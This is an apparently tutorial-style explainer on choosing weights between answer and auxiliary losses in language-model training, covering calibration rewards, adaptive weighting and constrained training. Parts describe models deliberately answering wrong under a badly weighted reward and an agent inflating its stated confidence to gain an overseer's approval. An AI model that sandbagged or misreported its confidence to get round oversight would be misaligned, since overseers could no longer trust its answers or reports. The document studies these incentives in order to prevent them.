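A proper scoring rule alone rewards certainty, and a model can be certain of being wrong. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could answer "Banana" with a confidence of 0 and get a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that adding the correctness reward removes this incentive. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

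which rises with p. If one answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another 0.3, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average, so the model should give the likelier one and state 60%. "Banana" earns 0.

Tan and colleagues link rewards like this one to the penalties for wrong answers described earlier. In a series of tests scored that way, each test has its own threshold t, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A model that states a confidence q in effect answers on every test with t below q and abstains on the rest. If each test has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total score is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward. A developer who uses RLCR therefore doesn't need to set the penalty for errors before training, because each user can choose a threshold later.

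### How a bad weight rewards deliberate errors

RLCR gives correctness and the Brier score equal weight. If correctness has weight k instead, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of kp − p(1 − p). This increases with p across the whole range from 0 to 1 only if k is at least 1. At a confidence of 0, a right answer incurs a Brier penalty of 1 and a wrong answer incurs none, so the reward for correctness must be at least 1 to offset the penalty.

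When k is below 1, the expected reward is negative if the answer's chance of being right, p, is between 0 and 1 − k. With k = 0.5, an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right earns −0.06 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer such as "Banana", given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model then does best by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than an even chance of being right. Dividing the reward by k gives correctness minus λ times the Brier score, with λ = 1/k, so λ must not exceed 1 if the reward is to avoid this incentive.

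| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 0.5 | Brier, k = 1 | Log loss, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The last column uses log loss instead of the Brier score. Log loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite k is large enough to rule out deliberate error. At k = 1, deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65.

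A larger k reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At k = ln 202, or about 5.3, the expected reward falls as p rises only when p is below 1/203. Tan and colleagues suggest removing the rest of the problem by limiting the stated confidence to values between 1/203 and 202/203.

### Testing the weight

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rewards. DeepMath and BigMath are sets of math problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The modified version removes two paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the necessary evidence. The table shows accuracy in percent.

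| | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| Brier, k = 1 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 |
| Brier, k = 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 31.9 |
| Log loss, k = 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 27.5 |
| Log loss, k ≈ 5.3 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
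| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the modified HotpotQA, the model with k = 0.5 lost 16% of its right answers to easy questions and 54% of its right answers to hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that the model will deliberately answer wrongly where it is least likely to be right. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

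That behaviour looks like abstention with a threshold of 0.5, which a developer might want. But on DeepMath the model gave up on almost every problem, including easy ones that it could otherwise solve about half the time. On BigMath, accuracy hardly changed, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time. A bad weight creates an incentive to fail, but the model does not always learn to do so in training. Tan and colleagues do not establish when it does, so a successful run with k below 1 does not guarantee success on another dataset.

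### RLCR on factual questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither. In a separate run, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems.

The measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into ten bins by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, with more weight on bins that contain more answers. "Other tasks" are six question sets for the first run and five for the second.

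| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA:** before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only RL | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics:** before training | 56.1 | 0.39 | 47.8 | 0.45 |
| Correctness-only RL | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |
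| SFT warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2 | 0.08 | 43.8 | 0.18 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The difference of 0.9 points on HotpotQA is nine questions out of 1,000, well within chance. On other tasks, RLCR's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of correctness-only RL after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics, so it does not seem to consistently raise or lower accuracy there. Correctness-only RL made calibration on other tasks worse than it had been before training.

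In mathematics, the model's analyses of its own solutions were often generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues added an SFT warm-up, first fine-tuning the model on 500 of its own solutions with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This version had the best calibration, so a developer who looked only at calibration error would have chosen it, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, four points below the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

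A model can also easily achieve low calibration error without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always gives 62% as its confidence has an error of zero. A better test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. RLCR reached 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on other tasks, while correctness-only RL was at 50% on both. In mathematics, RLCR scored 67%. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained only to judge the correctness-only model's answers, scored 78% there, but it roughly doubles the cost of running the system.

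The reward affects calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty does. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty as the RLCR model does, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's, and its responses shrank by more than half.

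RLCR does not itself reduce the number of wrong answers, and 38% of the model's answers on HotpotQA are still wrong. RLCR helps only if a person or program uses the stated confidence, for example by sampling several answers and weighting each one's vote by its confidence. Across seven question sets, this weighted vote was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote.

### What the theorem leaves out

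The theorem identifies the response with the highest reward, but a finite training run may not reach it. Tan and colleagues also tried a reward that meets all their conditions but penalises confident errors much more heavily, with a loss of about 3.6 for a wrong answer at 99% confidence. Accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only RL, even though in theory this reward should not have reduced accuracy.

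Ma and colleagues found that RLCR itself can lower accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and compared it with correctness-only RL, asking both models to state a confidence. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, RLCR lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.8%. It also scored 4 points lower on the 2025 AIME, but 2 to 3 points higher on the three other mathematics sets, so the average fell by only 0.9 points. Each AIME set has just 30 problems, so the large drop on the 2024 set is less worrying than it looks. In programming, accuracy fell on all three tests, with the largest drop from 32.0% to 26.7%.

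Ma and colleagues' proof that the two goals can conflict is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem. Damani and colleagues compare finished responses and assume that the model can choose its answer and its confidence separately, whereas Ma and colleagues consider a single training step that changes both together. With Ma and colleagues' separate rewards, average accuracy in mathematics was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and calibration was slightly better.

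A second gap is that p is the probability that the grader accepts the answer, which can differ from the probability that it is true. If the answer key wrongly lists Sydney, a model gets the highest reward by answering "Sydney" with full confidence. If a grader wrongly rejects a tenth of right answers because of their wording, a model that is always right gets the highest reward by stating 90% confidence. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers.

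The reward also depends only on the final answer and its confidence. A model can state a false date in its reasoning, reach the right answer anyway and receive the full reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. The theorem doesn't guarantee that calibration will carry over to new kinds of questions. On unfamiliar datasets, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

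### Confidence from agreement between answers

Stated confidence can also vary when the answer does not. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, sampled eight responses to one question from a model trained with RLCR. Three of them gave the same correct answer, the song title "Take It Easy", but with different confidences. Their method, CSR, doesn't ask for a confidence at all. It estimates one from how often the model's answers agree in meaning, and trains the model so that right answers agree and wrong ones do not. Each sampled response earns

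reward = correct + λ · agreement score

The agreement score is the share of the other samples that agree with an answer if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong. If seven of eight samples give the wrong answer "Sydney", each of those seven scores only 1/7. This scoring avoids the main danger of rewarding consistency alone, that the model will settle on a shared misconception.

However, the agreement score can penalize a correct answer when it is used alone. Suppose one sample says "Canberra" and the other seven name seven different wrong cities. "Canberra" matches no other sample and scores 0, while every wrong answer scores 1, so training makes the only correct answer less likely. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on this score alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

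With the correctness reward added, "Canberra" gets 1 and each wrong city gets λ, so the right answer gets the higher reward only if λ is below 1. Yu and colleagues therefore start λ at 0.8, when isolated right answers are common, and raise it along an S-shaped curve to 1.2. That final value is too high for hard questions. If two answers are right and the other six are wrong and all different, the right ones get 1.17 each and the wrong ones get 1.2. With three right answers, the right ones get more.

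The schedule made little difference. On a Qwen model, the final calibration error was 0.115 with the S-shaped curve, 0.125 with a straight-line increase and 0.118 with λ fixed at 1. The next table compares CSR with other methods on four sets of questions, which the models answered without documents. Accuracy is in percent, averaged from the published scores.

| | Llama: accuracy | Calibration error | Qwen: accuracy | Calibration error | Mistral: accuracy | Calibration error |
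|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6 | 0.17 | 33.2 | 0.26 | 42.9 | 0.20 |
| Correctness-only RL | 44.9 | 0.19 | 33.8 | 0.26 | 44.3 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 40.5 | 0.16 | 35.6 | 0.20 | 41.0 | 0.18 |
| CSR | 43.0 | 0.11 | 32.9 | 0.11 | 44.3 | 0.13 |

CSR had the lowest calibration error on every model, and its accuracy was at most 1.9 points lower than that of correctness-only RL. The comparison with RLCR is less fair because Yu and colleagues trained RLCR with documents, as in its original design, but tested it without them. CSR also needs 16 sampled answers to each question and 120 comparisons between them to produce a confidence score, whereas RLCR needs one response. Comparing shared words takes less compute than using a language model to judge agreement and has little effect on average calibration, but the resulting scores separate right from wrong answers less well.

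### When confidence decides whether a model may act

In RLCR, the stated confidence affects the reward only through the Brier score. The incentives change if high confidence also earns the model something else. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that states its chance of success before each action, and an overseer who approves the action only if that number reaches a threshold. The agent's payoff is

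w_C · (minus the Brier score) + w_A · (value of the task, if approved)

where w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always state its true chance of success and always get approval.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that on some tasks, the most useful action has a true chance of success below the threshold, and that the agent knows this chance but the overseer doesn't. It also counts the agent as calibrated only if its stated confidence is correct for each task separately. The impossibility follows almost immediately, because an honest agent reports a confidence below the threshold on those tasks and the overseer refuses.

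The paper's more useful calculation is of how much the agent gains by exaggerating. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the true chance of success is 0.6 and the task is worth 1. Stating 0.8 adds only 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score, so the agent gains by exaggerating whenever w_A is more than 4% of w_C. Even a small reward for autonomy can therefore undo calibration training near the threshold.

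An overseer who knows the weights can correct for this by raising the threshold. If w_A is 1% of w_C and every task is worth 1, a threshold of 0.9 admits exactly the actions with a true chance of at least 0.8, because exaggerating to 0.9 is worthwhile only for those. Once w_A exceeds 4% of w_C, even a threshold of 1 admits some actions with a true chance below 0.8.

Under the usual, weaker definition of calibration, the impossibility result no longer holds. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 70% on the other half could state 80% every time. It would pass a threshold of 0.8 on every task with a calibration error of zero, but the overseer would learn nothing about which tasks were risky. The result describes what a trained agent can achieve in use, and it applies to training only if training comes close to maximising the payoff.

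Lovén and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the agent both useful and honest, both of which give up full autonomy. One is a rule that the agent must send tasks below the threshold to a competent person or system, but someone has to enforce it. The other is a separate critic that states the confidence and is rewarded only for calibration, so it gains nothing from approval. The critic needs to know as much about the agent's chance of success as the agent does, because small errors near the threshold would let risky actions through.

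## How the weight is chosen

With a Brier-score reward, the weight λ has a theoretical upper limit. No such result exists for most auxiliary losses, so developers find λ by trial and error, let an algorithm adjust it during training, or set a limit on errors instead of choosing a weight.

### Grid search

In a grid search, the developer picks several values of λ, trains a separate model with each, and compares the models on held-out questions. Each value requires at least one full training run.

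The total training loss can't decide which model is best. It contains λ, and the run with λ = 0 may have the lowest total only because it leaves a term out. The developer needs the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and a view of how much harm a wrong answer does. In this invented example, three scoring rules pick three different weights:

| λ | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Right minus 3 × wrong |
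|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | −60 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 31 | 28 | −34 |
| 1 | 52 | 18 | 34 | −2 |
| 10 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 11 |

λ = 0 is the best choice if only accuracy counts. λ = 1 scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and λ = 10 scores highest when it is three.

The values of λ to try should differ by a roughly constant factor, as in 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. In the earlier example with a faulty answer key, the model gives Sydney a probability of 1/(1 + λ). These seven weights give probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.91, 0.77, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.09, which cover the range fairly evenly. Eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 10 would give no probabilities between 1 and 0.50 and seven below 0.25. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the grid should be wider. In the F-DPO experiments, for instance, the chosen value was λ = 100, the largest tested.

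*Rethinking Loss Functions for Fact Verification* (Mukobara, Shigeto and Shimbo, 2024) shows what a badly placed grid can miss. The classifiers in the study were trained to decide whether sentences from Wikipedia support a claim, refute it or do neither. One of the losses adds to the cross-entropy a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for the probability p of each wrong label. The original version of this loss fixes λ at 1. The table shows percent accuracy on the development set, which was held out from training and used for tuning, with extra weight on the rarer labels.

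| | λ = 0 | Best λ | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.08 | 78.13 (λ = 1/8) | 77.96 |
| BERT-large | 78.85 | 78.85 (λ = 1/32) | 78.68 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.55 | 80.62 (λ = 1/16) | 80.05 |

Mukobara and colleagues call the scores at λ = 1 "considerably lower" than the tuned ones. That overstates gaps of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.57 points, since 0.17 points is only 34 of the 19,998 claims. For two of the models, the λ = 1 run also used a different setting for the label weights. The comparison with λ = 0 matters more, because someone who tried only 0.5, 1 and 2 might have concluded that the penalty lowers the scores, when at the tuned weights it has almost no effect.

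### Plotting both objectives

A graph with one objective on each axis and a point for each λ shows more than any single score. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, drew one for toxicity, using the language-model loss plus λ times a KL penalty. Before fine-tuning, Llama 7B produced toxic text for 23.0% of prompts and scored 75.6% on commonsense questions. RL brought these figures to 15.2% and 73.2%, and the full version of their own method did better on both, with 14.2% and 73.6%. A simpler version had the lowest toxicity, 13.6%, but scored only 71.9% on the questions. Every method they tried lowered the commonsense score. One point per method can't show whether the simpler version is a worse method or the same method with a larger λ, but the curve they traced for the full version by varying λ helps to answer this.

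### How many runs

Two runs with the same λ give different results because the order of the training examples and other details are random. *GRAIN* (2026) reports results from ten random seeds for each of four language models on two tasks. With ordinary fine-tuning, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.35 to 19 points.

If SD is that standard deviation, a difference of d points between two settings is two standard errors from zero when each setting has about

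8 · (SD/d)²

runs. To detect a one-point difference, a developer would need 4 runs per setting for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics (SD 0.71), and 35 for the 14-billion-parameter version on medical questions (SD 2.08). Even then, a true one-point difference would pass the test only about half the time. Doubling the number of runs raises this to about 80%. For Mistral 7B on the medical questions, where the standard deviation was 19, the formula gives nearly 2,900 runs, so the developer should fix the unstable training first.

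A two-stage search takes 19 runs instead of the 35 needed to run all seven weights five times. It runs each weight once, then runs λ = 0 and the two best weights four more times each. The final comparison should use only the new runs, because the first scores of the two best weights are partly luck.

### Schedules

A schedule changes λ during training according to a fixed plan. A common form raises it in a straight line over the first T steps and then holds it constant:

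λ_t = λ_max · min(1, t/T)

The reason for starting with a low λ is that a model that hasn't yet learned the right answers may avoid a strong penalty in the easiest way, such as by giving every question the same answer. Lowering λ later is meant to let the answer loss recover some of the lost accuracy.

However, if training runs long enough, the final value of λ determines where the model settles. In the Sydney example, the probability ends at 0.5 whether λ was 1 throughout or rose to 1 halfway. A schedule makes a lasting difference only if training stops early or if the model could settle in several places. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, so a penalty introduced late may have little effect.

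There is little evidence that schedules help. The S-shaped schedule for the semantic-level reward hardly improved on a fixed λ. HARPO's gradual shift from creative writing to faithfulness tasks had a large effect, but it changed the training data, not the weight. A schedule also replaces one number with at least three: the starting value, the final value and the length of the change. A fair test would compare the schedule with two fixed values of λ, one equal to its final value and the other to its average.

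### Uncertainty weighting

Other methods adjust the weights in response to training itself. Uncertainty weighting gives each loss a trainable number s. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which each loss L contributes

e^(−s) · L + s

The factor e^(−s) is the weight. The added s stops the model from shrinking every weight to zero. Gradient descent with step size η updates s by

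s ← s + η · (e^(−s) · L − 1)

so s stops moving when the weight equals 1/L. With two losses, this amounts to

λ = L_answer / L_aux

If the answer loss is 1.2 and the auxiliary loss is 0.3, λ settles at 4. The method needs almost no extra computation. It also removes the problem of arbitrary units, because if a developer multiplies a loss by 10, its weight settles at a tenth of the earlier value and the weighted loss stays the same.

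But the formula doesn't account for the harm of a false statement. It also gives more weight to whichever loss is already smaller. If the auxiliary loss falls to 0.03 while the answer loss stays at 1.2, λ rises to 40. This is dangerous with a consistency penalty. A model can reduce that penalty to zero by always giving the same answer, and the penalty's weight grows as the model gets closer to doing so.

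*MultiDepth* (2019) reports an early success with learned weights. Its network estimates distances from a single photograph, with a classification task as the auxiliary loss, and the learned weights clearly beat both equal and hand-tuned ones. Beating hand-tuned weights is weaker evidence if they were tuned poorly.

### GradNorm

GradNorm looks at gradients instead of losses. It measures the length of each loss's gradient, multiplies it by that loss's weight w, and compares the result with a target. The weights then take a step to reduce the sum of the gaps:

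w ← w − η · ‖∇L‖ · sign(w · ‖∇L‖ − target)

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, and sign(…) is 1 if the weighted gradient is longer than the target and −1 if it is shorter. The target is the average weighted length, increased for losses that are improving more slowly than the others. After each step, the algorithm rescales the weights so that their sum stays the same. If the two losses improve at the same rate and their gradients have lengths of 2.0 and 0.2, λ moves towards 10. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes simpler related methods that set each weight from the ratio of the current loss to an earlier one.

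Making the two weighted gradients equal in length keeps one loss from dominating the other, but it doesn't ensure a good trade-off. When training on a fixed weighted sum settles, the two weighted gradients cancel, so their lengths are equal whatever the value of λ. Once both losses improve at the same rate, GradNorm's target is met at every such point, and where the model ends up depends on the path it took during training.

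*GradNorm* (2017) reports that a single GradNorm run beat all 100 networks trained with random fixed weights on three vision tasks, and that networks did worse the further their weights were from GradNorm's average weights. This evidence is limited because the random weights came from a uniform distribution, which rarely produces very small values, and the 100 networks trained for only 15,000 of the usual 80,000 steps.

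### Projecting conflicting gradients

PCGrad, the gradient surgery of Yu and colleagues, leaves the weights alone and changes the gradients. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂

and does the same to g₂ with the roles reversed. The model then takes a step against the sum. In the earlier two-parameter example, where g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), this turns g₁ into (3, 0) + 1.5 · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

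*Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, proves that with two losses, a small enough PCGrad step lowers both. It also proves that how fast one loss falls relative to the other depends on the square of the ratio of their gradient lengths. In the example, the squared lengths are 9 and 2, so the first loss falls 4.5 times as fast as the second. If one gradient is 10 times as long as the other, its loss falls 100 times as fast. A developer who uses PCGrad therefore still has to choose a scale for the auxiliary loss. Dividing each projected gradient by its length reduces the dependence from quadratic to linear.

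PCGrad stops when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, since the projections are then zero. That can happen anywhere on the trade-off curve, so the developer can't directly control how much accuracy the model loses. Computing separate gradients also slows training. According to Xin and colleagues, training with such methods can be up to 35 times slower than with a plain sum of the losses on some benchmarks.

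### Adaptive methods against fixed weights

In the 2022 studies by Xin and colleagues and by Kurin and colleagues, these algorithms did no better than a well-tuned plain sum. Xin and colleagues add that which algorithm is best can depend on how the score is calculated. MGDA, which searches for a direction that lowers every loss, beat GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score and Chinese for 10%, but lost to both when the languages counted equally. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these algorithms mostly work by reducing overfitting. They also note that several of the papers that introduced the algorithms reported scores on validation data, which makes it easier to overfit to the benchmark.

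Hu and colleagues replied by showing that weighted sums can miss parts of the trade-off curve, although in their simple networks this happens only with three or more losses. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argue that the earlier tests were too easy. They compared 16 methods, including equal weights, on a task that combines recognising one handwritten digit with redrawing another, and most of the newer algorithms clearly beat equal weights. On street scenes, the advantage appeared only when they added a third task and more types of object.

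This is a fair criticism of equal weights, but not of tuned ones, which Gama and Grassi also found competitive. It also doesn't support using the older methods, since neither PCGrad nor uncertainty weighting did well enough on the digits to be included in the later tests. When the two tasks were similar, every algorithm performed about as well as equal weights.

Recent tests on language models had similar results. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, used DPO to train Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them. The gradients for understanding and generation were almost perpendicular, but in the 7-billion-parameter version the generation gradient was about 14 times as long. Weights in the style of GradNorm settled at 0.93 for understanding and 0.07 for generation. A fixed weight of 0.92 for understanding, calculated in advance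 from the lengths of the two kinds of output, worked as well. PCGrad, which removes conflict between gradients, didn't help because there was hardly any. None of the differences between these methods was statistically significant.

In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained 63 small transformers to generate coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids. The average score on the two tasks was 0.814 for a plain sum of the losses, 0.815 for a GradNorm-style method and 0.820 for a PCGrad-style one. The amount of gradient conflict early in training did not reliably predict the final trade-off, and suppressing the conflict did not improve it. Weights based on output length, which had worked for Janus-Pro, scored only 0.614. They shrank the generation gradient, which was already the smaller one.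 This is a reason to measure the gradients rather than infer their sizes from token counts.

*GRAIN* reports the best result for PCGrad. PCGrad raised average accuracy in six of eight comparisons when applied to gradients from random groups of training examples. On medical questions, it raised the accuracy of the unstable Mistral model from 46.1% to 69.9%, the largest gain, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72.6% to 66.4%.

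None of these experiments combined an answer loss with a factuality loss. Until one does, a tuned fixed weight is the sensible default for two losses, and an adaptive method is worth the extra work only if it performs better.

### Limits in place of weights

Few people can say whether λ should be 0.3 or 3, but many could say that no more than 10% of answers should contain a false claim. Constrained training starts from such a limit and adjusts λ, now called a multiplier, to meet it:

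λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured rate − limit))

The multiplier λ rises while the measured rate violates the limit and falls while the rate is within it. Between updates to λ, the model trains on the usual weighted sum of the two losses. The measured rate only sets λ, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, but the auxiliary loss does.

Suppose that λ starts at 1, η is 5 and the limit on the hallucination rate is 10%. Three updates might go like this:

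| Update | Measured rate | Rate minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.08 | 1 + 5 × 0.08 = 1.40 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.04 | 1.40 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.60 |
| 3 | 9% | −0.01 | 1.60 − 5 × 0.01 = 1.55 |

A developer who cares more about accuracy can instead minimise the auxiliary loss while keeping the answer loss within, for example, 0.05 of its value at λ = 0. The multiplier μ then applies to the answer loss, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/μ. In either case, the developer should measure the losses on held-out questions, because a model can meet the limit on its training data and exceed it on new questions.

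In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a classifier that checks claims against documents. They made paraphrases by translating the text into French and back. One constraint limits how much the predictions for the original and the paraphrase may differ, and another limits the cross-entropy on the paraphrase. Across 11 test sets, the average F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, was 79.73 with adjustable multipliers and 77.29 with fixed ones.

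This is weaker evidence for multipliers than it seems. Lin, Hong and colleagues don't state the fixed value or report a search for a better one. They also set every limit to zero, and because neither measured quantity can be negative, the multipliers never fall. Their method is therefore closer to a schedule that slowly raises λ than to one that finds the weight needed to meet a limit.

If no model can meet the limit, the multiplier λ grows until the penalty far outweighs the answer loss. The step size also needs tuning. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which uses multipliers to keep generated text below a toxicity limit, reports that large optimisation steps make faster progress at first but can overshoot as the penalty grows, while small ones need more iterations.

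The multiplier can also fail when the trade-off curve has a dent. In the earlier three-model example, a limit of 0.8 on the auxiliary loss should select the balanced model B. But B never has the lowest weighted sum, so training would switch between A and C, with the multiplier hovering around 1. Adding a squared penalty for exceeding the limit can solve this. With a coefficient of 20 and no other penalty, B has the lowest score, 0.7. C scores 1.0, and so does A, which has an answer loss of 0.2 and exceeds the limit by 0.2 (0.2 + 20 × 0.2² = 1.0).

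*Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses a squared penalty of this kind in supervised fine-tuning and gives each training example its own limit and multiplier. Separate limits keep a good average from hiding a few very bad answers. But the limit on a mislabeled example might be impossible to meet without harming performance elsewhere, so one version of the method lets each limit relax, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation.

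### Choosing with a statistical guarantee

A model may meet a limit on 500 held-out questions by luck. The Learn then Test procedure controls this risk. The developer lists candidate settings from safest to riskiest and, for each, calculates how likely results at least as good would be if the true error rate were above the limit. If that probability is below 5%, the setting passes and the developer tests the next one. The developer stops at the first failure and can use any setting that passed. The probability of accepting a setting that breaks the limit is then at most 5%.

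When the limit is 10% wrong answers and there are 500 questions, a setting passes with at most 38 wrong answers (7.6%). An observed rate of 9% would fail, even though it is below the limit.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, used Learn then Test to make a language model faster. Their model skips its remaining layers when its confidence in the next token passes a threshold, also written λ. Learn then Test picks a threshold that keeps the quality of the text within a set tolerance, and the model ran up to three times as fast. This λ is a decision threshold that can be changed without retraining the model, not a weight in a loss.

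The same procedure would work for choosing a threshold for abstaining. It could also be used to choose among finished models trained with different weights, but the guarantee would cover only those models, not a new one trained with the same λ. The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the ones in the test.

### How a sweep can mislead

The more settings a developer tries, the better the best one looks. Even if the penalty has no effect, the best of four runs will beat a single baseline run by about one standard deviation on average. A fair estimate needs data that wasn't used to choose the setting.

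Xu and colleagues describe no separate validation data for the PRISM sweep, and its row for λ = 0.1 is also the main reported result for Qwen3-4B. The weight may therefore have been chosen on the same data used to report that result. The two larger models would provide a cleaner test if λ was fixed before they were trained.

The fact-checking study illustrates how much this can matter. Mukobara and colleagues' preferred loss penalises only confusion between "supports" and "refutes". Together with the label weights, it beat plain cross-entropy by an average of 0.66 points on the development set, where they had chosen λ and kept the best of three runs. On the official test set, whose labels are hidden from researchers, the average gain was about half that, at 0.35 points.

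A sweep can also be worthless from the start. Morbiato, Romano and Persona (2025), in *Grounded Visual Factualization*, describe a loss for a model that answers questions about images: cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty for contradicting known facts. Their sweep looks ideal, with results that improve steadily up to λ = 1 and decline slightly at λ = 2. But their introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results". The word may be a slip, but other details make the results hard to believe:

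- The penalty counts contradictions in the text that the model generates. As explained earlier, such a count has no gradient, and the paper describes neither RL nor a smooth substitute. As written, every λ would give the same model.
- The open-ended test has 30 questions in each category, yet one reported score is 0.31, which would mean 9.3 right answers.
- The paper says how long its authors "anticipate" training will take, not how long it took.

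Its numbers are not evidence for any value of λ or for the method. Checking that a penalty can affect training takes a few minutes and should come before interpreting the results. A smooth curve doesn't make the results more trustworthy, because single runs usually give jagged results, as PRISM's did.

### A procedure for two losses

1. Decide how many right answers are worth losing to avoid one wrong answer, or set a limit on wrong answers. Do this before seeing any results.
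2. Set aside validation questions for choosing λ and test questions for the final result. Grade right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.
3. Train several models at λ = 0 with a well-tuned learning rate. Their spread shows how large a difference has to be to mean anything.
4. Check that the auxiliary loss has a gradient, then measure the lengths of both gradients. Divide the length of the answer gradient by that of the auxiliary gradient, and use the result as the middle of the grid.
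5. Train one model at each of five to seven weights, from about a hundredth of the middle value to a hundred times it. Plot accuracy against wrong answers, and widen the grid if the best weight is at the edge.
6. Repeat the two best weights and λ = 0 with new random seeds, tuning the learning rate equally carefully for each. Choose between them using only the new runs.
7. Run the chosen model and the λ = 0 model once on the test questions, and report both results, even if the penalty turns out not to help.
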